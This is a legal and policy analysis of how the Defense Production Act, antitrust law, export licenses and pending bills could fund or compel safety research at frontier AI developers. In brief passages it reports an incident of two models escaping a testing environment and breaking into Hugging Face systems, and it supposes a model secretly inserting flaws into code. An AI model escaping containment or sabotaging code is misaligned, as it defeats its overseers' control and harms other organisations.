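The steel and tariff cases both concerned presidents who used compulsion. Two other parts of the DPA work only with willing companies. Title III lets the government pay for industrial capacity, and section 708 lets competitors make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. A developer that takes the money or joins the agreement has little reason to sue, so the major questions doctrine is much less of a threat to either, though their weakness is that developers can refuse to take part.

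### How Title III spends money

Section 301 lets the government guarantee a bank's loan to a company, and section 302 lets it lend the money itself. Section 303 covers purchases, promises to purchase and some subsidies, and lets the government install its own equipment in a private factory. The money must go to a "domestic source", which according to the Congressional Research Service means a business in the United States or Canada, or in some cases Australia or the United Kingdom.

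Section 303, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, normally requires the president to make three written findings before the government signs a contract:

- The item is essential to the national defense.
- Without the government's help, American industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time.
- The deal is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

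The president must also notify two congressional committees of the shortfall. If total spending on one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government has to wait 30 days and get an act of Congress authorizing the larger amount. Congress has passed such acts for narrow purposes, including up to $200 million for electronics that withstand radiation and up to $85 million for high-purity beryllium.

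The rule is looser for loans. The U.S. Code's *Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply* (2023) requires only the notice and the 30-day wait for a loan that takes the total past $50 million, although Congress must already have provided budget authority for it. If the government had spent $30 million on a shortage of testing equipment, it would need a new law to buy another $30 million worth, but could lend a manufacturer that sum 30 days after giving notice.

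The president can usually avoid the section 303 requirements. He may waive them during a national emergency, or if he personally determines that the government must act to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. The text does not require the emergency to be related to the purchase, so any of the dozens of emergencies already in force might suffice. Presidents of both parties have used the waiver, and Trump signed another for the Pentagon in February (Federal Register, *Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303*, 2026).

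Money is a harder limit. Title III spending comes from the DPA Fund, which can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money from one fiscal year to the next. Any excess goes back to the Treasury. New appropriations don't count toward the cap in the year they arrive, so Congress can still provide much more. It has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion in one pandemic relief law. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027.

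### The energy awards of 2026

In July 2025 Congress put $1 billion into the Fund without specifying what it was for, because budget rules discouraged detailed instructions. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind. Together with the refinery money in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), the main announcements were:

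| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | up to $425 million |
| Oil refineries | up to $150 million |
| A coal export terminal in Oakland, California | up to $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | up to $50 million |
| A gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These total up to $742 million. The findings behind them are broad. One was that American military operations and allies' energy security depend on sufficient natural gas, and another was that transformers and transmission lines are essential to the national defense. Trump also used the waiver in each of the energy determinations he issued in April.

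Grabow of the Cato Institute objects that administrations of both parties use the Act to subsidize industries they favor. The record supports him, since some members of Congress had made a similar complaint about President Biden's use of Title III for clean energy. Roll Call also noted that officials announced several of the 2026 awards alongside Republicans in competitive midterm races. Experts were skeptical of the administration's promise that the refinery money would lower fuel prices, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

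The awards stretch the definition of national defense less than they might seem to, because Congress included energy production in it. They stretch the idea of a shortfall more, because cheaper gasoline is a different goal from making sure the armed forces have fuel.

### Whether AI safety could count as a shortfall

A president could easily write a finding like these about AI. A finding that the country lacks the means to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons would arguably have a closer link to national defense than the Oakland coal terminal does. The president can designate any technology as critical, and Roll Call's account of the $1 billion doesn't suggest that Congress legally reserved the money for energy.

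If the president made the normal findings instead of waiving them, some kinds of safety work would qualify more easily than others. A secure facility where government testers could run classified tests on unreleased models is a good candidate. It involves buildings and equipment, the government would be the main customer, and a private company has little reason to build one on its own.

Title III also fits testing and monitoring tools fairly well. Section 303 lets the president support the "rapid transition" of emerging technologies from commercial research to national defense, and from government-sponsored research to commercial use. If a university team with a federal grant wrote software that detects hidden reasoning in a model, the government could use Title III to pay a company to turn the prototype into a product that every developer could buy. It could also pay to adapt a developer's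 internal monitoring system for the military.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is harder to fund under the act. Much of it is basic science that yields no product, so an official could not easily specify what the government was buying or when it would arrive. The official could make a good economic argument that the market produces too little of this research, because a developer that pays for a discovery shares the benefit with its rivals and the public. But section 303 concerns the capability to supply a particular item. Section 302 might help, since it allows loans for "the development of technological processes" and expressly includes nonprofit research corporations. But during a national emergency the president must find a reasonable assurance of repayment, and a nonprofit that gives its results away would have trouble providing that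 assurance.

A contract's effect also depends on its size. If a researcher costs $1 million a year in pay and computing power, $50 million would support 50 researchers for a year. That could transform a small testing organization but would hardly change the plans of a company that can afford frontier training runs.

A large developer could also accept the money without doing any more safety work. If it already planned to spend $200 million on safety and the government contributed $50 million, it could cut its own spending to $150 million. The contract would need to require the company to maintain its existing safety budget, and the government would need to check that it did. Such conditions are a normal part of public funding. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) lists conditions on federal funding, along with the DPA itself, among the most promising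 existing powers for overseeing AI.

The government could buy part of a developer. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would purchase $400 million of its preferred stock, a deal that the company attributes to section 303 in its filings. The statute doesn't mention buying shares, and the pending reform bill, H.R. 7688, would bar any purchase that gave the government 15 percent or more of a company. A smaller stake might give officials some influence over safety policy, but the developer would have to agree to sell it.

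H.R. 7688 would make larger AI projects easier to fund by raising the Fund's carryover cap to $2 billion and ending the requirement for an act of Congress above $50 million. But it would also abolish the waiver, so officials would have to find that a shortfall exists, which is the requirement general alignment research has the most trouble meeting.

### Why developers hesitate to make joint promises

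Public money does little about competition, which may be a bigger obstacle to safety research than cost. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to set aside a tenth of their computing power for safety research. A developer that does so loses 8 points of progress on its products, but its research is worth 5 points to each developer because both can use the results.

| | Rival does the research | Rival skips it |
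|---|---|---|
| Developer does the research | 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Developer skips it | 5 | 0 |

Each developer scores higher by skipping the research, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and get nothing. Each would have gained 2 points if both had done it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same kind of dilemma in the debate over slowing AI development. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gave an example from the Pentagon dispute. Hours after the government dropped Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

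The companies could solve this by promising each other that they will all do the research, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Lawfare explains, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

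A joint pause in development carries antitrust risk because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers stop work on similar models after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A Lawfare analysis found little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, since section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing.

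A safety research floor, a required minimum share of a developer's resources for safety, is probably easier to defend in an antitrust case than a pause. The companies would still compete on price and release new models whenever they liked, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. But the floor would limit how much computing power each company could use to compete with the others, and a plaintiff could call that an agreement to slow innovation. The safety benefits might not help the companies much in court, because courts applying the rule of reason look at effects on competition, and a lower risk of disaster is a different kind of benefit. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect triple damages, so a company's lawyers may advise against taking even a modest risk.

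Federal officials have not removed the antitrust doubt. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Companies can ask the department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review a plan in advance, but Just Security reports that an answer often takes months. It adds that a law protecting registered research ventures generally doesn't help AI companies, because their work moves too fast for formal contracts. A research floor would need a formal contract anyway, so that objection is weaker here. A more serious problem is that each company would do its own research, so the arrangement might not count as a joint venture.

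### How a voluntary agreement comes about

Section 708 of the DPA offers a way around this, and Congress made its antitrust protection permanent, as Neenan and Nicastro explained in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). The section, also in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, sets out a long procedure:

1. The president finds that current conditions "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or to the programs that prepare the country for it.
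2. The president can delegate the job to a Senate-confirmed official, who becomes the sponsor. The sponsor must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the attorney general's approval to go ahead.
3. The sponsor must have rules in place for making and running agreements. Writing new ones requires a public notice, a comment period and the attorney general's approval.
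4. The sponsor chairs meetings to draft the agreement, with the Justice Department and the FTC in the room. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead. Outsiders may attend unless the subject qualifies for a closed session, as classified information and trade secrets do. Someone must keep a verbatim transcript, which the public can read apart from the protected parts.
5. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would do the job, and that the companies could not reasonably achieve the purpose without one.
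6. While the agreement runs, companies keep records that the government can inspect, and a federal employee attends their meetings. The sponsor or the attorney general can change or end the agreement at any time.
7. The agreement expires after five years unless both officials renew it.

If an event damages or destroys critical infrastructure, the president can personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary, and the sponsor can skip the early consultation with the attorney general and the FTC.

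In return, participants get a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, both civil and criminal. The defense covers the drafting talks as well as the finished agreement, but only if the president or a delegate started the process, so developers that met privately and asked for protection afterward would not have it.

The defense is narrower than immunity because someone can still sue the company, which must then prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct was within the agreement's scope, and that the government actively supervised the arrangement. If executives at a safety meeting also agreed on a price for their chatbots, section 708 would not cover the price agreement.

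### From medical supplies to munitions

Companies have mostly used section 708 for supply problems. The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the Pentagon in a military emergency.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this authority in 2020 for medical supplies. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's agreements with manufacturers and distributors as a way to coordinate information-sharing. The companies needed legal protection to coordinate. If two distributors of surgical gowns both rush to supply Detroit, for example, Cleveland may get nothing. The distributors could prevent this by agreeing on who will serve which city, but without government approval that would look like dividing up customers, which is illegal per se.

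The agency published the main agreement in August 2020, five months after Trump declared a national emergency over the pandemic. That was slow for an outbreak, though quick for a federal procedure, which suggests that section 708 is better for planning ahead than for reacting to a sudden danger from an AI model. Using section 708 also takes trained staff, and the agency later acknowledged that it might not have had enough to manage its use of the DPA during the pandemic.

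In the latest presidential finding, Trump concluded that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks may impair the supply of munitions. He made the finding under section 708, in a memorandum addressed to Hegseth as Secretary of War that he signed on June 11, 2026, and the Federal Register (2026) published it the following week. The memorandum lets Hegseth arrange voluntary agreements, subject to the usual consultation with the attorney general and the FTC. It does not order any company to produce anything, although the news that Trump had "invoked" the Act may have suggested compulsory orders.

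Rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems are among the parts in shortest supply, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Officials told The Washington Times (2026) that they wanted to bring defense companies together in ways that could otherwise violate antitrust law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that it was unclear what such agreements would add to the Pentagon's existing dealings with its contractors.

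The memorandum is useful for AI because it had to establish so little. Its finding is two sentences long and contains no figures. Because the finding concerns conditions that "may" pose a threat, a president would have to prove only that the conditions for an AI disaster might exist, not that one was likely.

### A shared minimum for safety research

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce sponsors an agreement under which each frontier developer devotes at least a tenth of its computing power to safety research. Each company reports its figures to the department, which tells the others only whether everyone has met the minimum. That way the companies don't learn the size of one another's training runs.

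The attorney general's finding would probably be the hardest step. An opponent could argue that the agreement was unnecessary because any developer could set aside a tenth of its computing power on its own, with little antitrust risk. The government would answer that developers hold back because they expect rivals to take advantage, and a promise that binds only one company doesn't remove that concern. That answer is convincing if the companies confirm it, preferably on the transcript.

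If the attorney general approved the agreement, it would remove most of the antitrust exposure and some of the fear of being undercut. In the example above, a developer that skipped the research would still earn 5 points, but the other would find out and could stop too. Both would then earn nothing in later years, so a company that cares about those years has a reason to keep its promise.

Joining would be voluntary, however, and section 708 contains no penalty for leaving. The companies could try to write one into the agreement, such as a deposit that members lose if they quit early, but the government would have to approve the term and a court might have to decide whether to enforce it. A developer that thought it was about to pull far ahead would have the most to gain from leaving, and that might be the most dangerous time for it to leave. Chinese developers would be unlikely to take part,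 and American members would worry about losing ground to them.

The government could also weaken the arrangement. A new sponsor could cut the minimum from a tenth to a fiftieth, redirect the research toward making weapons more reliable, or end the agreement and the antitrust defense with it. Members could keep doing the research individually, but they would again have no agreement committing their rivals to do the same.

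People writing online about AI risk have suggested that section 708 could give legal cover to leading developers that want to limit supply together. There seems to be no public proposal to use it for a research floor. Most of the recent effort has gone into changing antitrust guidance instead. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the FTC and the Justice Department to create clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, as part of a review of their guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

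Safe harbors would be simpler to use, and they may well be enough for sharing test results. But agency guidelines mainly describe when the agencies will sue. They don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, whereas section 708 provides a defense against both. For a commitment that could cost each company billions of dollars in computing power, that stronger protection might justify having meetings transcribed and attended by a federal employee.

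## A test case: ordering developers to spend a fifth of their computing power on safety

Suppose a president orders each frontier developer to devote 20 percent of its research computing to safety research for as long as it trains frontier models. Research computing means the chips a company uses for training and experiments, not those that answer customers' questions. Safety research means work on making AI systems do what people intend, detecting when they don't, and preventing dangerous uses. Companies would have to comply with this order, whereas joining an agreement under section 708 to set a minimum for safety research would be voluntary.

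The figure is ambitious but not outlandish. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, though it disbanded the team less than a year later.

### The price of the order

Take a developer with 100,000 AI chips for research, and assume that an hour on one chip costs $2. The order covers 20,000 chips, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the cost is

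20,000 × 8,760 × $2 = about $350 million a year.

A developer that already uses 5,000 chips for safety would have to move another 15,000, lowering the added cost to about $263 million. The real loss could be larger, because a company that expects to finish its next model a month late will value the lost computing time at more than $2 an hour per chip.

The president could ask the government to pay for the safety work or make the developers pay. Funding five developers of this size would cost about $1.75 billion a year, more than twice the uncommitted money that the DPA Fund can carry from one year to the next. A president would therefore probably prefer to make the companies pay, as they do for most regulation. But under rated orders, the usual way to compel work under the Act, a customer pays for the work.

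### Reporting the share

Section 705 would let the Commerce Department find out how much safety research developers do now. The department could ask how many chip-hours they spent on it last year, which is a factual question like those in its ordinary surveys.

"Safety" work is hard to define. Training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it both safer and easier to sell, so someone has to decide whether that training counts as safety work. A vague question would push the company toward giving opinions, and compelling it to report opinions raises First Amendment problems. Commerce could mostly avoid this by defining narrow categories, such as red-teaming for biological weapons, and asking for the hours spent on each.

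There is also an old political objection. Bullock recalls that President George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. Bush's remark binds nobody. (The government assessed the AI industry itself in 1994, when the questions must have been easier.)

Commerce could very likely require this report, but a developer that truthfully reported using 3 percent of its computing power for safety would have fully complied with section 705 and could continue at that level.

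### Buying the research with a rated order

To use a rated order, the government would need an agency to buy the research with money Congress had appropriated for a suitable purpose, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to sign contracts without an appropriation to cover them. Suppose the Air Force has $350 million it may spend on AI safety, and it orders a year of research using 20,000 of the developer's chips.

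The Air Force could point out that the developer is "capable" of the work, as section 101 requires, because it has the chips and staff and already does this kind of research. It could also argue that the research is a service under the Act's broad definition.

But the developer does the research for itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a supplier may refuse an order for "a service not performed". The government would argue that the developer plainly performs safety research. The developer would answer that it performs none for customers, just as a newspaper with its own delivery trucks is not in the trucking business. The developer's reading is more natural, since the rule is about what a supplier offers to buyers.

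The own-use exception fits in-house research even better, if research counts as an "item" and the developer has filled no outside orders for it in the past two years. Publishing a paper does not fill an order, but testing another company's model under a paid contract might. Suppose the developer now uses 5,000 chips for safety research and did 1 percent of that work for paying customers. It might have to accept rated orders for the same share, or 50 chips, far fewer than the 20,000 the president wants.

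Commerce could direct the company to accept anyway. The dispute would then be over the Act itself and James Baker's objection to compulsory orders for things a company doesn't ordinarily supply.

A rated order also needs a specific delivery date. The Air Force could order 500 red-team tests of a model it uses, with the results due on June 30, but it could not sensibly order a solution to AI deception by the end of September. If it ordered only computing time, it would be buying something the developer doesn't sell.

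A funded order for defined tests on a model that the military uses would have a good chance in court, especially if the developer already tests models for others. An order to spend a fifth of the company's research computing on safety would probably fail, because it requires a share of the company's effort without identifying a product to deliver.

The government could do better by turning to cloud companies instead. Bullock mentions a suggestion that agencies use priority ratings to get computing time from them in a crisis. A cloud company sells computing time to the public, so it couldn't claim that its computers were only for its own use. The government could buy time on 20,000 chips and let university researchers use it. The researchers would lack access to the developers' unreleased models, which would limit what they could study, but the government could be fairly sure they wanted to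 do the work.

### Reserving, capping or diverting the chips

An allocation order applies to shares of capacity, so it looks like a closer match. The three kinds of allocation order in eCFR's *Subpart F—Allocation Actions* would affect the developer quite differently.

A set-aside could reserve 20,000 chips, but only "in anticipation of the receipt of rated orders". If the government had no money to place those orders, the chips would sit idle at a cost of $40,000 an hour, and the only safety benefit would be a possible delay to the next model.

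An allotment could cap other uses. Commerce might let the developer use at most 80,000 chips to make its models more capable. But the developer could then use the remaining 20,000 to serve customers, or rent them to another company, instead of using them for safety.

A directive comes closest to the president's order, because it can divert facilities from one purpose to another. A government lawyer could draft one that moved 20,000 chips from product research to safety research, citing the same "upon such conditions" wording that the government could have tried against Anthropic. The company would also have fewer grounds to refuse a directive than a rated order. A recipient that can't fully comply must tell Commerce at once, explain why, and do as much as it can in the meantime.

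The president might not need to make the civilian-market findings, because a developer using its own chips isn't distributing them to anyone. If a court disagreed, the Secretary of Commerce would have to write the findings and send them through two White House advisers for the president's approval, which wouldn't stop an order the president already wanted.

Making the findings honestly would be harder, though the first is easy because AI chips have been scarce. The second, on hardship in the civilian market, depends on defense programs needing the chips, and the armed forces would get none from this order. An official would have to argue that national defense requires more safety research and that safety researchers are short of chips. But the developers have plenty of chips and have chosen to use most of them on other work. The government would be disagreeing with their priorities, and if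 it could call that a shortage, it could redirect almost any company's research.

Commerce's rules cause more trouble. They allow allocation only when rated orders would not be enough, which the government would find hard to show if it had not tried to buy any safety research. Each allocation order also needs an end date, so the president could not impose a permanent floor, although Commerce could issue a new order each year. The requirement to spread the burden fairly among suppliers helps the government, because taking the same percentage from every developer is a reasonable way to do that.

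Legal scholars have noticed how broad the statute is. Baker, quoted by Rozenshtein, describes the allocation language as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Bullock considered a related plan, in which the government would give scarce chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, or order the others to put safer work first. He called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I, but he also found the argument that the DPA covers only production and never restriction legally dubious. Commerce's 2026 directive on scrap metal and battery waste supports his view of that argument.

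The order would probably lose in court, even though the allocation power's wording supports it better than any other existing law does. Nobody seems to have used the power to set a company's research agenda, and a court applying the major questions doctrine would want clearer words than "allocate". A short directive after a real incident would be more likely to survive. If a model that the military relied on began inserting hidden flaws into code, and Commerce told the model's developer to put a fifth of its chips on the problem for 60 days, many judges would let the order stand.

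### A condition on an export license

Commerce can attach conditions to export licenses, so it could try to require the research that way. Anthropic offered computing power for joint research and testing while its models were under export controls in June 2026. A developer with many foreign customers might well accept a research condition to keep them.

It is uncertain how closely the condition must relate to the export, because courts seldom review these licenses. The Supreme Court considered a similar issue with building permits in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), where a city would let a shop expand only if its owner gave up land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court held that such conditions must have a real connection to the harm the project would cause and be roughly proportional to it. The rule protects landowners, not exporters, but a judge deciding whether Commerce had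 gone too far might ask similar questions.

Conditions could range from closely related to barely related:

- The developer fixes a known jailbreak in the model it wants to export. This is about the exported item itself.
- It researches how to detect foreign spies who use the model. The connection is still close.
- It researches how to make this family of models resist jailbreaks in general. The connection is looser but defensible.
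- It researches how to control future models that it may never offer abroad. Commerce would struggle to explain what this has to do with an export.

The flat 20 percent requirement would also fail a test of proportion. A developer that earned 5 percent of its revenue abroad would have to commit the same share of its computing power as one that earned half. Either could avoid the condition by giving up its foreign business, and for the first, that might cost less than complying.

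An export license could probably require research tied to the exported model, but a fifth of all research computing would be too much to require. But developers would find it very hard to challenge the condition in court, so Commerce might get more through negotiation than a judge would let it demand.

### The missing foreign transaction

The hypothetical order would require an American company to move its own chips from one group of its employees to another. IEEPA requires a foreign interest and a foreign threat, and both are hard to find here.

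The government might rely on the fact that most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. IEEPA lets the president block imports, so he could perhaps allow chips in only for companies that promised to do safety research. That condition would not apply to the 100,000 chips already in the developer's data centers, because no foreign seller has an interest in them once they are paid for.

In 2024, Bullock made the more modest suggestion that the government might require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, if courts did not treat the product as protected informational material. Unlike the 20 percent order, that plan involves foreign customers, but it would require testing, not research. IEEPA gives the weakest support for the 20 percent order of any power considered so far.

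### Wartime production and seizure

Two older laws let the government take over a factory if its owner refuses a military order. One is section 18 of the Selective Service Act, which Truman could have used against the steel companies in 1952.

Section 18 covers "articles or materials" Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work, according to the text in Justia's *Utilization of industry* (2019). The president must first consult the National Security Resources Board, which the government abolished in 1953. If an order will cost more than $25 million, he must also notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days, not counting longer congressional breaks, as PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry* explains. The $350 million order is 14 times that threshold.

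If the company still refuses, the president may take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency run it. The U.S. Code requires the government to pay fair and just compensation, and the usual employment laws still apply to the workforce.

A version of a model made specially for the military might count as an article that Congress had authorized the Pentagon to buy. General safety research almost certainly would not, because it is neither an article nor something meant exclusively for the armed forces. If a developer refused an order for the military model, the government could perhaps seize a data center to produce it, but would have no clear authority to use the chips for anything else.

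The same statute has a passage on steel that closely resembles the hypothetical order. It lets the president require steel producers to reserve, in equal proportion, "such percentages" of their production as the armed forces' orders need. The U.S. Code makes compliance obligatory and gives it priority over the producers' earlier contracts. Here Congress explicitly gave the president power to demand a fixed share of a named industry's output. A developer's lawyer would rely heavily on this passage, since there is no similar sentence about computing power.

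The second law, in the title of the U.S. Code that governs the armed forces (title 10), allows seizure only "in time of war or when war is imminent". An official might argue that fighting like that with Iran in 2026 meets this condition, while a developer would argue that Congress must declare war first. The law also covers only plants that make arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies, or that could easily be converted to make them. A data center running models for the military might qualify as a source of supplies. Research into the behavior of models that nobody has built yet would be much harder to classify that way, even during a major war.

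Neither law could support the order in ordinary conditions. They could matter more as threats, because a company that refused a narrower, properly funded military order would risk losing control of its data center.

### Whether the government would owe compensation

If the developers had to pay for the research themselves, they would probably sue for the money under the Fifth Amendment. It bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

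The most helpful case for developers is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up, and the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. A demand for 20 percent of a developer's chips sounds similar, but the developer would keep its chips and whatever its researchers discovered, while the growers had to give up their raisins.

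An older case about gold mines is a closer match, and it favors the government. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their equipment and workers could go to more useful industries. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay the owners, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. If officials could close a whole mine without paying its owner, they could probably also redirect a fifth of a computing cluster without paying the developer.

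The answer would change if officials chose the projects, sent in their own researchers and kept the results. The government would then be using the chips much as if it had borrowed them. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had to compensate the owner of a coal mine it had seized and run during a labor dispute. A developer might likewise recover roughly the $350 million rental value. It probably would not recover profits lost because a rival released a better model first, since courts usually award the market value of what the government took.

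The company would normally have to comply and sue for compensation afterward, so a takings claim would have more effect on who pays for the research than on whether it happens.

### Directing particular researchers

Suppose a president worries that a company would obey the order by giving 20,000 chips to its least experienced staff, so the order names 50 leading researchers and requires them to work on safety.

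The company can reassign its employees to safety work, but they can resign. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also bars "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), a criminal case, the Supreme Court read that phrase to cover work compelled by physical force or by law. An order that threatened a researcher with prison for quitting would fit that description almost exactly. Title I would not authorize such an order anyway, because section 101 excludes employment contracts.

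A limit on the company alone is less of a problem. The government could require a developer to offer safety jobs, or forbid it to use certain chips for anything else, as long as the researchers stayed free to leave. The gold mine order worked this way. The government closed the mines in the hope that the miners would move to other industries, but did not order any miner to take another job.

The military draft is an exception to the Thirteenth Amendment, and in 1950 Congress passed a special draft for doctors. Congress could conceivably draft AI researchers too, but that would take a new law, and the researchers would be very reluctant to serve.

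### Counting hours and getting effort

An inspector can check that 20,000 chips ran safety experiments all year. It is much harder to check that anyone was trying to learn something. A developer that resented the order could meet it like this:

| What the developer does | Share of research computing |
|---|---|
| Continues its existing safety research | 5% |
| Relabels work on making its products more reliable | 8% |
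| Reruns old safety tests on every minor version of its models | 7% |
| Total | 20% |

The company would not have to lie about any of this. Reliability is part of safety, and rerunning tests sometimes finds a new problem. But the order would have produced little research the company wasn't already doing.

Commerce could adopt a tighter definition of safety research, but if only interpretability counted (the study of what happens inside a model), developers would neglect other approaches that might work better. Officials could instead judge the results, but good research often fails, so a year without a discovery doesn't prove that nobody tried. Outside auditors with access to the experiments would help more, since an experienced researcher can often tell a serious project from a padded one. A criminal penalty for willful violations would help little, because a prosecutor would have to prove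 that a developer made an experiment weak on purpose.

Some of the ability to do this work also lies in knowledge that researchers have never written down, such as which training methods tend to fail and why. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, treats this tacit knowledge as central to how far the government can coerce a developer. It matters even more for safety research than for production, because researchers at a seized laboratory would have to keep coming up with new ideas, while a seized factory can go on making shells to an old design.

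These problems would remain even if Congress authorized the order. They are strong reasons to ask for specific things, such as a working monitor for a particular model or access for outside testers, and to require a fixed share of computing power only where developers mostly agree with the goal.

### What legal surveys have concluded

Bullock's 2024 survey for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, remains the broadest public review of these powers. Bullock considers whether, without new legislation, the government could track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. His short answer is "no", but he ranks the laws that could do part of the job, with the DPA first, followed by export controls and emergency powers.

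The survey concerned licensing, not research quotas, so it doesn't directly answer the hypothetical. Bullock thought officials were unlikely to use Title I aggressively because recent administrations had been hesitant, but less than two years later Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act. Bullock's caution about what courts would accept is still reasonable, though, since no court has ruled on Title I and AI.

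Bullock was more optimistic about federal contracts. The Procurement Act lets the president set policies for government purchasing, and courts have generally required only a "reasonably close nexus" between a policy and an economical, efficient purchasing system. Bullock expected courts to uphold a requirement that all AI-related contracts include safety conditions. He even thought the government could bar its contractors from dealing with companies that ignored the conditions.

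That may be too optimistic for a research floor. Several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the same law to make contractors' employees get vaccinated, partly because the rule reached so far beyond the contracts. Requiring a seller to commit a fifth of all its research computing to safety is harder to defend as good purchasing than testing the model an agency is buying. A developer could also escape the condition by giving up government work.

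Later writers have mostly narrowed the list. A 2026 analysis in Lawfare of whether a president could make developers submit models for vetting began with the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, but quickly dismissed the last two. Bullock had discussed the Communications Act at greater length. During a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of that act lets a president close or take control of certain devices that emit radio waves, and the definition might cover most computers and data centers. He considered such a use unlikely and completely unprecedented. Even if it worked, shutting down a data center would not produce any safety research.

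*Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, takes a more favorable view, arguing that relying on existing powers is the most effective way to promote safe AI, at least in the near term. It also looks for gaps that need new laws or rules. The two positions are compatible, because an agency can do a lot with its powers over particular uses of AI and still be unable to tell a developer what to research.

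A new statute would also face lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how companies might use the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment to challenge laws that restrict AI development or research. The 20 percent order would invite a free speech claim because it treats research differently according to its subject. The government would reply that it was regulating the use of machines, and that researchers could still study and publish whatever they liked. The government's argument seems stronger, but the order would be legally safer if it set the minimum by computing time and let the company choose the projects.

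### The bills that would add new powers

Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would give the government direct powers over frontier AI:

| Bill | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Government testing before release, in a program run by the Department of Energy |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (2026) | Notice to Commerce within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents |
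| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | The technical means to shut a model down, and obedience to emergency orders from Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Published safety plans, audits, incident reports, and obedience to emergency orders from Commerce |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the testing program because participation in government testing was voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Nathaniel Moran described his incident-reporting bill as an early-warning mechanism, PYMNTS reported. A president could probably get similar reports under section 705, so Moran's bill would mainly add a permanent duty to report by a firm deadline.

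The AI Kill Switch Act followed a July 2026 accident in which two OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes possible orders ranging from slowing a model down to shutting it off. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill would require research only indirectly, since a developer that couldn't reliably stop its own model would have to learn how.

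The most detailed bill is Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. Obernolte criticized the 2023 reporting duty, but his bill would regulate AI companies far more heavily than that duty. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

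Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to spend a minimum share of any resource on research. Under the proposal, though, a developer that wrote a 20 percent commitment into its safety plan would have to keep it or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The developer could drop the commitment by changing the plan and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

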